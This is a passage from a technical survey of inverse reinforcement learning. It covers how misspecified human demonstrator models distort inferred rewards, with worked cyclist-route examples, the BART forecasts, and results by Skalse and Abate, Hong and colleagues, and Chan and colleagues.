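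This is a much harder test than predicting next month's choices, because the fit contained no information about subsidies. But a preset payment for one action is close to the kind of change whose effects can be predicted with the least knowledge of the reward. The method also assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of their child's wages. A rival model by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2001) allows the two to have different effects, but estimating that difference requires data from families who received the subsidy. Todd and Wolpin also used their model to predict how a permanent programme would affect family size, but the experiment was too short to test that prediction.

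Earlier tests had mixed results. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) compared two models' forecasts of how older workers would respond to a retirement bonus that a firm offered in 1982. Both models were fitted to data from before the offer. A model of forward-looking workers predicted the response better than a statistical model with no reward function. Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast young men's later occupations. Their reward-based model did better than a direct statistical model for white-collar work but worse for blue-collar work.

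### San Francisco's new railway

Predicting the use of something new is harder, because nobody has yet chosen it. In the early 1970s McFadden's team surveyed commuters around San Francisco before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) opened. They fitted a softmax model to the commuters' existing choices and used it to forecast how people would travel to work once the trains were running. In 1975 they interviewed the same people again. McFadden (2002) gives the results in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*:

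| Way of getting to work | Actual share | Forecast share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART's own early forecast of total ridership was also far too high, at 258,500 riders in 1975 compared with an actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

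McFadden says that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. Its forecast for bus and BART together was 15% too high, so the near-perfect forecast for BART was partly due to errors that cancelled out.

A similar model did much worse. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, Train (1977) fitted a softmax model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened and tested it on workers surveyed afterwards. It predicted that 12.3% would use BART, but only 6.8% did. Almost all of the error came from overestimating how many would walk to the station. The model predicted 7.5%, but the actual figure was 0.6%, or four people.

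Softmax can exaggerate the use of near-duplicate options, as in the red bus and blue bus puzzle. To check whether this caused the error, Train tried two models in which people first choose between driving, carpooling and public transport. These still overestimated public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original model. Poor data explained some of the remaining errors. The walking times to bus stops came from a plan of the 1980 network, which included bus lines that didn't yet exist, so the recorded walks were too short.

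The more important problem was that the forecast treated walking to BART as equivalent to walking to a bus, apart from measured differences such as time and cost. When Train fitted a new model to data from after the opening, he found that walking to BART had significant drawbacks that the measured variables did not include. As this case illustrates, we can estimate a new action's value from existing choices only to the extent that the action is a mixture of things people already choose between.

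### An ant with two disabled legs

The best-known transfer experiment with adversarial IRL (AIRL) changed the transitions directly. According to Rawat and Rust, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The same joint commands now produced different movements, so the old way of walking no longer worked.

The comparison method was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which, like AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL's classifier learns how often the demonstrator reaches each state and takes each action there. Those frequencies depend on how the original body moves, so a reward taken from the classifier is tied to that body. AIRL tries to remove this dependence by separating the reward from a potential. After the injury, the GAIL ant failed completely, while the ant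 trained on the AIRL reward developed a new crawling gait.

The experiment shows that a learned reward can be useful in a changed environment where copied behaviour isn't. It is weaker evidence about people. Rawat and Rust note that economic problems rarely meet the conditions for AIRL's guarantee, because people usually care about the action, such as the price they pay, and not only the state.

### Reproducing the person or doing better

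A researcher who trains a policy on the fitted reward has to choose a $\beta$ for that policy. The fitted value reproduces the person's behaviour, including their errors. A traffic planner needs this, because simulated cyclists who never make mistakes would produce unrealistic traffic. A higher value makes the policy choose the option with the higher fitted reward more often. At junction 3, route A is better by one minute according to the fitted model, and the cyclist takes it two times in three. With five times the fitted $\beta$, the policy would take it 97% of the time. This reduces her average loss from 20 seconds to 2 if her other choices are mistakes, but makes her worse off if she has reasons for them that the model doesn't capture.

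Potential shaping is harmless here as long as the transitions stay the same. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that changing the noise distribution doesn't affect whether a prediction depends on the choice of reward. In the park example before the new path, under both rewards, a cyclist with $\beta=5$ would ride through the park on 0.7% of mornings. After the city builds the path, the prediction is 99.3% under the true reward and practically zero under the false one, so a higher $\beta$ widens the disagreement.

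Errors that do affect predictions in the original environment are more dangerous. Suppose an app plans a trip to a part of town the cyclist has never visited, where there are 221 routes. Twenty of them take 10 minutes and 200 take 13. The last takes 9.5 minutes but includes a flight of steps. Her record contains no steps, so the fit gave them a weight of zero. But she hates carrying her bicycle, and this route is as bad for her as a 15-minute ride, so we count it as 15 minutes. If she chose for herself with $\beta=1$, her trips would average 11.0 minutes. The table shows what happens when the app chooses.

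| $\beta$ used by the app | Share of trips with steps | Average cost according to the fitted reward | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 12% | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 38% | 9.8 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 88% | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| No limit | 100% | 9.5 | 15.0 |

At $\beta=2$ the app does better than the cyclist because it avoids most of the 13-minute routes. At higher $\beta$ it gains little more from avoiding slow routes and increasingly chooses the one route that the fitted reward overrates. The fitted reward of its choices keeps rising while the true result gets worse, which is called over-optimisation.

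Some errors make a wider search less useful without making it harmful. Suppose the true values of the routes follow a bell curve, and the fitted values contain independent errors that follow a bell curve of the same width. The best-looking of 10 routes will seem better than average by 2.2 standard deviations of the true values, but will actually be better by 1.1. With 1,000 routes, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The wider search still helps, but by only half as much as it appears to. The harm comes from errors that are rare and large compared with the real differences between good options, like the one about the steps.

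A stronger optimiser is also more likely to find such errors, because it reaches situations the demonstrator didn't. Rawat and Rust report Kang and colleagues' finding that methods like GAIL constrain the values of actions only in situations the expert visited. Elsewhere the values could be almost anything, and a policy that searches widely will favour actions whose values happen to be too high. Chess doesn't have this problem because the reward for winning is known exactly, so programs that play against themselves have surpassed the best human players by optimising harder.

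A learner using an inferred reward can also outperform its demonstrators. In the simulated moon-landing task from 2025, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method beat the best demonstrator, but the same algorithm without personal terms did not, so stronger optimisation alone was not enough. The method did better by separating what the demonstrators had in common from their individual deviations. Doing so can't remove a mistake that all the demonstrators make. In the 2026 road-crossing study, simulated pedestrians got across more often than the real ones, perhaps partly because of the game's penalties and bonuses. A higher success rate would be an improvement in a robot, but it makes the simulation a less accurate model of pedestrians.

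A programmer can't use held-out behaviour to decide how far to raise $\beta$. The likelihood is highest near the value that reproduces the person's behaviour, and it falls as the policy stops making the person's mistakes, even if the person would welcome the change. To choose a higher value, the programmer needs another measure of success, such as the cyclist's ratings of the app's routes.

Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights also helps. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the cyclist doesn't mind steps and a 10% chance that she dislikes them as much as 5.5 extra minutes of travel. On average, the steps are then as bad as 0.55 extra minutes, slightly more than the half-minute they would save. An app that maximises expected reward would therefore avoid the steps at any $\beta$ high enough to rule out the slower choice, even though taking them is better under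 the single most likely reward.

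## How far a wrong demonstrator model can distort the reward

No simple demonstrator model describes people exactly, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only a slightly wrong reward. Two results on this question seem to conflict. Skalse and Abate proved that very small errors in some parts of the model can ruin the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. The results can both be right because they rest on different assumptions about which rewards a person might have.

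### Two standards for an inferred reward

Suppose a person with true reward $R^*$ behaves according to a rule $g$, so their policy is $g(R^*)$. The researcher assumes a different rule $f$ and, with unlimited data, finds a reward $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if $\hat R$ is close enough to $R^*$ for every $R^*$. They also require that $f$ can produce the observed behaviour, and that inference with $f$ succeeds when the person does follow $f$.

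They use two standards for whether $\hat R$ is close enough to $R^*$. The strict standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order by expected reward, while the lenient one requires only that both have the same optimal policies.

For example, suppose three routes take the cyclist 10, 11 and 20 minutes. She takes the fastest on 80% of mornings and each of the others on 10%, however slow they are. A researcher who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta=1$ will infer that the fastest route is better than each of the others by $\log 8$, or 2.1 minutes. This reward has the right optimal policy, but it gives the 11-minute and 20-minute routes the same value. It also ranks a coin toss between the 10-minute and 20-minute routes, which averages 15 minutes, above always taking the 11-minute route. The inferred reward therefore meets only the lenient standard. That would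 be enough for an app that always recommends the best route, but if the city closed that route, the reward would give the app no basis for choosing between the other two.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the three usual demonstrator models tolerate.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
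|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | None | None |
| Softmax over $Q^*$ | A wrong $\beta$ | Any error, if the best actions are still the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong $\beta$ | A wrong $\beta$, and others with no simple description |

The optimal-demonstrator model isn't robust to any misspecification, because it treats whatever the person does as optimal. If a person's behaviour differs from what the model predicts for their true reward, the inferred reward must have different optimal policies from the true one. Even when the model is correct, it can't meet the strict standard except in a problem with one state and two actions. For example, knowing that the 10-minute route is best doesn't show how the other two routes compare.

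Softmax over $Q^*$ tolerates much more error in the demonstrator model under the lenient standard. The fit gives the highest value to the most likely action in each state, so it recovers the optimal policy as long as the person's most likely action is the best one, whatever the exact pattern of their mistakes. This condition fails if someone reliably makes the same mistake, like the cyclist who has never heard of the back streets.

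To see why only a wrong $\beta$ preserves the whole ranking, we need to know which rewards rank policies identically. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. They proved that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- potential shaping, which moves reward between now and later
- redistribution, which changes the reward for different outcomes of an action but keeps its average the same
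- multiplication by a positive number.

The first two changes don't affect Boltzmann-rational behaviour, while multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$. If the inferred reward always has the right ranking, the person must therefore be choosing by softmax with some $\beta$, though perhaps not the one the researcher assumed.

This $\beta$ may differ between people with different rewards, but for each person it has to be the same in every state. If the cyclist's $\beta$ halves after dark, a researcher who assumes it is constant will infer that a minute matters half as much at night. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policy, but it is higher for wasting three minutes at night than for wasting two by day.

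The same argument explains the result for maximum causal entropy under the strict standard. Under the lenient standard, Skalse and Abate place this model between the other two. Its weakness is that a person who follows it can be more likely to take a worse action if that action leaves more options open later. In the earlier two-step trip, this made the longer right-hand routes look better to a researcher who assumed softmax over $Q^*$. The opposite mistake is also possible, so neither of these two models, the most common models of noisy choice, is safe to use on people who follow the other. If the right-hand routes are half a minute shorter and the cyclist follows softmax over $Q^*$, a researcher who assumes maximum causal entropy will infer that they are 0.19 minutes worse.

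The tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ probably extends beyond these two models. In their later unified account, Skalse and Abate consider any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. If multiplying the reward by a positive number never affected behaviour, one could shrink any reward almost to zero without changing the policy. By continuity, every reward would then produce the same policy as a reward of zero. A useful continuous model must therefore depend on the size of the reward, and getting that size wrong doesn't change how the reward ranks policies.

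### A slightly wrong discount factor or transition model

Suppose the cyclist can ride along a canal path for 5 minutes and then a lane for 6, or take a ring road for 12. She discounts each later step by $\gamma=0.99$, while the researcher believes $\gamma=0.98$. Compare her with a second cyclist whose reward is very strange:

| | Canal path | Lane | Ring road | Value of canal route, $\gamma=0.99$ | Value of canal route, $\gamma=0.98$ |
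|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cyclist | −5 | −6 | −12 | −10.94 | −10.88 |
| Second cyclist | −203 | 194 | −12 | −10.94 | −12.88 |

If both cyclists discount by 0.99 and have $\beta=1$, they each take the canal route on 74% of mornings, and the researcher can't tell them apart with any amount of data. But when the researcher compares the routes using a discount factor of 0.98, the canal route is best under the first cyclist's reward and the ring road is best under the second's, so any single reward the researcher infers must be wrong about at least one of them.

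Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises however close the two discount factors are, unless actions have no effect on which state comes next. It affects every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three in the table of tolerated errors. The proof relies on using a larger potential when the discount factors are closer. In the example, the second cyclist's reward comes from shaping with a potential of 200 minutes, which the error of 0.01 in the discount factor turns into a difference of 2 minutes. With an error of 0.001, the same difference would require a potential of 2,000 minutes.

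A wrong transition model causes similar trouble through redistribution. The lift bridge route takes the cyclist 10 minutes on the 80% of mornings when the bridge is down, and 20 on the rest. At −1 per minute, her average reward is −12. Another cyclist loves watching ships, so for her the trip is worth −18 with the bridge down and +12 with it up. Her average is also −12, so the two behave identically. If the researcher believes that the bridge is down on only 75% of mornings, the averages become −12.5 and −10.5. With a reliable street worth −11, the researcher's model then implies that the first cyclist should avoid the bridge and the second should take it.

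Preferring simpler rewards among those that fit equally well doesn't restore either guarantee, because Skalse and Abate prove in their unified account that how a learner chooses between such rewards makes no difference under either standard. Ruling out some rewards in advance can help. If the first cyclist's reward must be a fixed cost per minute, fitting it with $\gamma=0.98$ gives a cost of 0.95 instead of 1, a small error. But this only works if the true reward is in the permitted set, so the researcher replaces an assumption about discounting with one about what the cyclist could want.

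The wrong discount factor also does less harm when the researcher uses it consistently. Under softmax over $Q^*$, an app that plans with the same mistaken 0.98 will still recommend the canal route, because the fitted reward reproduces her preferred action with that discount factor. The error matters when someone corrects the discount factor, changes the roads or reads the reward as a description of what she wants.

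### Measuring the size of the error

These theorems only cover whether a ranking is exactly right, so they don't distinguish a small error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses this by using a distance between rewards. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would be misleading, because it can be huge for a reward and a positive multiple of it, which rank policies identically, and tiny for two very small rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

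Their measure, a STARC distance, first replaces each reward with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it. It then scales each of these to length 1 and takes half the distance between them:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert,$$

where $s(R)$ is the standardised reward. A distance of 0 means the same ranking of policies, and 1 means the opposite ranking. The distance also limits regret. If someone switches to a policy that $R_2$ rates at least as highly, the resulting loss under $R_1$, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

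Skalse and Abate showed that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transitions rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one. This is because two people with almost opposite rewards can behave identically, and no inferred reward can be much closer than 0.5 to both. By the paper's formula, 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the two rewards and a right angle gives 0.71, although Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly a right angle. A reward of zero everywhere is exactly 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between policies, so the worst-case guarantee is no better than if the researcher had ignored the behaviour and reported zero reward.

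The paper also gives an exact condition for keeping the error below a chosen limit. For the two noisy models, each person must behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. With the constant from the later unified account and a limit of 0.1, that reward can differ from the person's true reward by about 20% of the length of the part that affects behaviour, as well as by any change that preserves the ranking. The condition is hard to check for real people because it depends on their true rewards.

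Another theorem shows that if a model is continuous, small errors in the policy itself can lead to a reward with almost the opposite ranking. The proof uses people who are nearly indifferent between their options. A cyclist who takes the faster route 50.1% of the time seems to like speed, and one who takes it 49.9% of the time seems to dislike it. The 2024 paper shows that requiring rewards to have a minimum length doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward longer without affecting behaviour. In practice, the theorem is a reason for caution when inferring preferences from choices that are close to random, but not for doubting that someone who takes the faster route 80% of the time prefers it.

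### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues measured the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's behaviour:

$$D(\pi_{\text{true}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{true}}(a|s)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{true}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(a|s)}.$$

The divergence between the demonstrator model and the person's actual behaviour is how much the model's average negative log-likelihood exceeds the best possible score. If someone takes an action 80% of the time and the model predicts 74%, the divergence is about 0.01. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred weights. This measure was used instead of regret because, in some new environments, even a small difference between two rewards can cause large regret.

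The first theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. It shows that for any recorded data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones. The recorded actions are even the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take.

In their example, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. A low $\theta$ favours low numbers and a high $\theta$ favours high ones. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality observes one choice, $a=1$, and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But suppose $\theta$ is actually close to 0, and the person is attracted to a tiny interval around 1, where the probability density is a billion times higher than the model predicts. If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide,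 the person picks a number in it only about once in a million choices, so their behaviour is almost identical to the model's prediction.

Here, "most likely" means only that the density is highest at the number 1. A typical record from this person would contain low numbers and lead to the right answer. The proof starts with the data and then invents a demonstrator with a quirk at exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues accept that this is unlikely to happen in practice. The theorem also puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between any two possible weights, which can't always be right. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the inferred value is 0.5, the squared error is at most a quarter, but the theorem requires it to be above a half.

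The second theorem is more encouraging:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi_{\text{true}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}})\big],$$

where both policies use the true weights $\theta^*$, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least $c$.

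With unlimited data, the inferred weights maximize the assumed model's average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, weights at distance $d$ from this peak have a log-likelihood at least $\frac{c}{2}d^2$ lower, and this applies to the true weights. But no model can predict the person better than the person's own choice probabilities, so the log-likelihood at the true weights is below the peak by at most the divergence. The published proof takes a different route, and its last step treats a quantity that may be negative as a divergence, a problem this shorter proof avoids. With limited data, random sampling adds a further error, which Hong and colleagues set aside by assuming that the correct model would recover the true weights exactly.

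The bound is weak when $c$ is small. For the cyclist's choices at junctions 1 and 2, the average curvature in the flattest direction is only 0.02 at the fitted weights, so $2/c$ is at least 98. Suppose her true preferences imply taking route A on 80% of mornings at junction 1 and 50% at junction 2, but a bias changes these shares to 85% and 43%. The average divergence is only 0.009, but the fitted penalty for a minute rises from 0.69 to 1.01 and the penalty for a crossing from 1.39 to 2.30. The squared error is therefore 0.93, about 100 times the divergence. Most of this error is in the overall size of the weights, though, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The exchange rate only changes from 2 minutes per crossing to 2.3.

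Strong log-concavity rules out the strange attraction in the first theorem, because there the probability of the recorded action jumps when $\theta$ reaches its true value. The assumption can also fail in ordinary planning problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone move up therefore supports two separate ranges of the parameter, and a small change in behaviour could move the best fit from one to the other. Taken literally, the assumption fails even for a single choice between two routes when there are two weights to find, because some changes in the weights leave the difference in reward between the routes the same. But the proof needs the curvature only on average over all the choices.

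The theorem also seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's results on discounting. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_{\text{model}})(1-\gamma_{\text{true}})}\,\big|\gamma_{\text{model}}-\gamma_{\text{true}}\big|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. They give a similar bound for wrong transitions. A small error in $\gamma$ should then produce a small error in the weights. But if the weights are free enough to allow potential shaping, the likelihood is completely flat in some directions, so $c$ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition. The objection is strong when every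 road has its own reward, and weaker when there are two or three well-chosen features.

Even then, the bounds can be too loose to show that the error is small. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.98 in place of 0.99, the formula gives an upper bound of 200 on the divergence. Experiments, including those Hong and colleagues ran, are therefore needed to tell whether the error is small in a realistic task.

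### Why a wrong rationality coefficient can still do damage

According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong constant $\beta$ is harmless, but overestimating it raised regret considerably in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the reward be any size, so the fit can make up for a wrong $\beta$ by rescaling the reward. In the simulations, every candidate reward had length 1, so the fit could not rescale it, and the program inferred each reward from only five responses.

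Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a minute costs the cyclist 1 and that she doesn't care about time. On ten occasions she picks a route that is one minute faster than the alternative. Then, once, she picks one that is three minutes slower. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed $\beta$:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Probability that she cares about time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 81% |
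| 5 | 0.06% |

If the demonstrator's true rationality coefficient is $\beta=1$, assuming half that value makes little difference, but assuming $\beta=5$ lets one slip outweigh ten sensible choices. Four times as much data with the same proportion of slips would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

We can add a third possibility, equally likely at the start, that each minute lowers her reward by 0.2. With $\beta=5$, this predicts exactly the same choices as a penalty of 1 per minute with $\beta=1$. The probability that she cares about time then returns to 81%, and the inferred reward ranks her routes correctly. The theorem relies on this rescaling, which a researcher rules out by fixing the length of the weights.

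The amount of data matters when the prior allows a rescaled reward but makes it unlikely. If the researcher assumes $\beta=5$, gives the cost of 0.2 a prior probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between the other two costs, the eleven choices give an 8% probability that the demonstrator cares about time. With four times as many choices in the same proportions, that probability rises to 87%. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, rescaling would not have fully corrected a wrong $\beta$ for multi-step behaviour, because their formula keeps the weight on entropy fixed.

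A wrong $\beta$ can cause trouble even after a perfect fit, if someone combines the inferred reward with a penalty measured separately. For the cyclist, the fitted product of $\beta$ and the penalty per minute was 0.693, so a researcher who assumes $\beta=5$ will infer a penalty of 0.14 per minute. This still ranks all her routes correctly. But suppose a new toll is as bad for her as one extra minute, and an app's designer subtracts 1 for it, assuming that a minute has a penalty of 1. The app will then count the toll as about seven minutes and send her on long detours to avoid it.

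## Experiments with the wrong demonstrator model

The worst-case theorems don't establish how much error a wrong demonstrator model causes in an ordinary problem. Most studies measure this by simulating people with a chosen reward and bias, inferring the reward under a different model, and comparing the inferred reward with the chosen one.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, built simulated people by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. An optimal planner repeats the update

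$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

until the values settle. Each bias changes one piece of it:

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | $T^n$, rescaled to sum to 1, replaces $T$ |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less likely, than they are |
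| Prospect bias | $\log(1+R)$ replaces a gain, and $-c\log(1+\lvert R\rvert)$ replaces a loss |
| Focus on extremes | The best moment of a trip counts for more than the sum |
| Short-sightedness | A lower $\gamma$, or only $h$ rounds of the update |
| Hyperbolic discounting | $(R+V)/(1+kV)$ replaces $R+\gamma V$ |

For example, a cyclist with an illusion of control of $n=2$ treats an 80% chance that the lift bridge is down as $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2)$, or 94%. She therefore expects the bridge route to take 10.6 minutes and prefers it to the street, which always takes 11 minutes, although the bridge route actually averages 12.

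Chan and colleagues tested these people in 20 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. Three states each gave one of four possible rewards, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The researchers observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior. They scored it by log loss, minus the log of the probability given to the true reward function. Keeping the prior regardless of the behaviour scores $\log 64$, or about 4.16.

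### Why a known bias can reveal more

When the researcher knew the exact bias and had 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias made inference better than it was with optimal people, at one or more strengths of the bias. Strong optimism helped most. However, many other bias strengths made inference worse.

A researcher can infer a reward from behaviour only if different rewards lead to different behaviour, and optimal behaviour is often the same for many rewards. Suppose one option has reward $\theta$, which may be 1, 2 or 3, and the other has reward 0. An optimal person always takes the first option, whatever $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so with enough data the researcher can tell the three values apart. This works only because the researcher knows $\beta$, which fixes the scale of the reward.

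Short-sightedness can help in the same way. Chan and colleagues placed a traveller on a slippery five-by-five grid with a hole and two reward cells, each worth between 0 and 4. When one cell is worth 4, an optimal traveller detours around the hole to reach it whether the other cell is worth 0 or 1. A traveller who plans only five steps ahead goes to the other cell only if it is worth 1. An observer can therefore tell these two values apart from the short-sighted traveller's route, but not from the optimal one.

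The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, where a driver merged into a lane between two slower cars. In one test, the researchers had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed. In another, they estimated all the weights by maximum likelihood. They knew how far ahead the driver planned.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (1.386 for the prior) | Similarity of estimated and true weights (1 is perfect) | Return from using the estimated weights (1 is optimal) |
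|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about the weights. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The similarity figures may be too favourable, because the search for the weights started from the true values. The last row also shows that a policy can perform fairly well with badly wrong weights, at least in the scene used to infer them.

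### When the researcher assumes Boltzmann rationality

Chan and colleagues then inferred rewards from the same biased people while assuming that they were Boltzmann-rational. This assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves, and the results could be worse than keeping the prior. That cannot happen on average when the model is correct, because a bias can then at worst make behaviour uninformative.

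Suppose the short-sighted traveller plans only four steps ahead. The upper cell is worth 4 but is more than four steps away, so she goes to the lower cell, which is worth 1. There are 25 equally likely pairs of values, so the true pair starts with a probability of 4%. A researcher who knows about her limited foresight learns only that the lower cell is probably worth something, and the probability of the true pair rises to about 4.4%.

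A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the demonstrator compared both cells and preferred the lower one. Ignoring slips and discounting, this choice has a probability of about $e^{-30}$ under the true pair when $\beta=10$. After a single trip, the true pair's posterior probability falls to about 1 in 130 trillion. With $\beta=0.5$ it would fall only to 1.5%, so assuming too little noise causes much of the immediate drop. But a lower $\beta$ doesn't correct the mistaken belief that she compared both cells, and more trips like this one would still push the probability towards zero.

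A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of this damage. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another, by confusing a low discount factor with a fixed horizon, also gave better results than that assumption. But the researcher needs a precise model to learn more from biased people than from optimal ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) questions whether passive observation can provide such a model, because a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in a rescaled environment.

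### A demonstrator who is still learning

People also change their behaviour as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even methods that allow for people's errors usually assume a fixed policy. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested this assumption with simulated people who updated their estimates of each action's value after every trip.

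People's choices while they are learning can show preferences that their later choices don't. Suppose two buttons each produce an apple or a banana at random, with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. Now suppose someone who is still learning presses the left button and gets an apple. They will tend to press it again if they like apples and switch if they don't.

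One experiment used a grid much like Chan and colleagues', with 25 possible rewards. When the researchers modelled a learner as someone with a fixed policy, the true reward's probability was barely above its prior of 4%, even after 181 trips. Modelling someone with a fixed policy as a learner was about as bad. When they modelled learning but got one of its parameters wrong, the true reward usually had a probability of at least 20%. Early trips are the most misleading if a researcher wrongly assumes a fixed policy, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them.

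### How reward error grows with model error

Hong and colleagues, who proved bounds on the reward error under certain conditions, also measured how this error grows as the demonstrator model gets gradually worse. In three small grids, a person could travel past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Only the goal's value was unknown, and the researchers calculated the results from exact visit frequencies, so there was no sampling error.

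Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go astray and took the dangerous route to the goal. Others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. A researcher who assumes accurate beliefs and normal foresight would overestimate how much the overconfident people value the goal and underestimate how much the short-sighted people do. For both biases, Hong and colleagues found that small differences between the person's policy and the model's produced small reward errors, and that the error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence between the two policies. In one grid, a false belief about the moves distorted the inferred reward more than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more. The change in behaviour therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

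These grids limited how bad the results could get. The researchers considered only values between 1 and 4 for the goal, so they could not overestimate its true value of 3 by more than 1.

The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They estimated the pad's position from the behaviour of simulated pilots. Some pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished training. The partly trained pilots harmed the estimates less than Giles and Chan's learners did, perhaps because each pilot's policy stayed fixed during observation and each dataset contained 10,000 observations for estimating one number.

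For a test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a version of the game with simpler controls. They pooled the recordings and trained a single policy on them by behaviour cloning, rather than choosing a bias in advance. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then built a series of demonstrator models that followed the cloned policy with probability $\alpha$ and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As $\alpha$ rose, both the KL divergence and the reward error fell, with no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error.

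This is encouraging, but the test is less demanding than it appears. The researchers inferred the reward of the cloned policy rather than of a real person, and that policy averages out differences between the ten players and includes any cloning errors. Raising $\alpha$ also moves the model straight towards that policy, until the two are identical at $\alpha=1$. Real improvements to a model can be more uneven. For example, a researcher may account for a player's false belief about gravity but leave out their slow reactions.

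### Options the person never considered

A demonstrator model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. The error is in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which should sum over only the options she considered.

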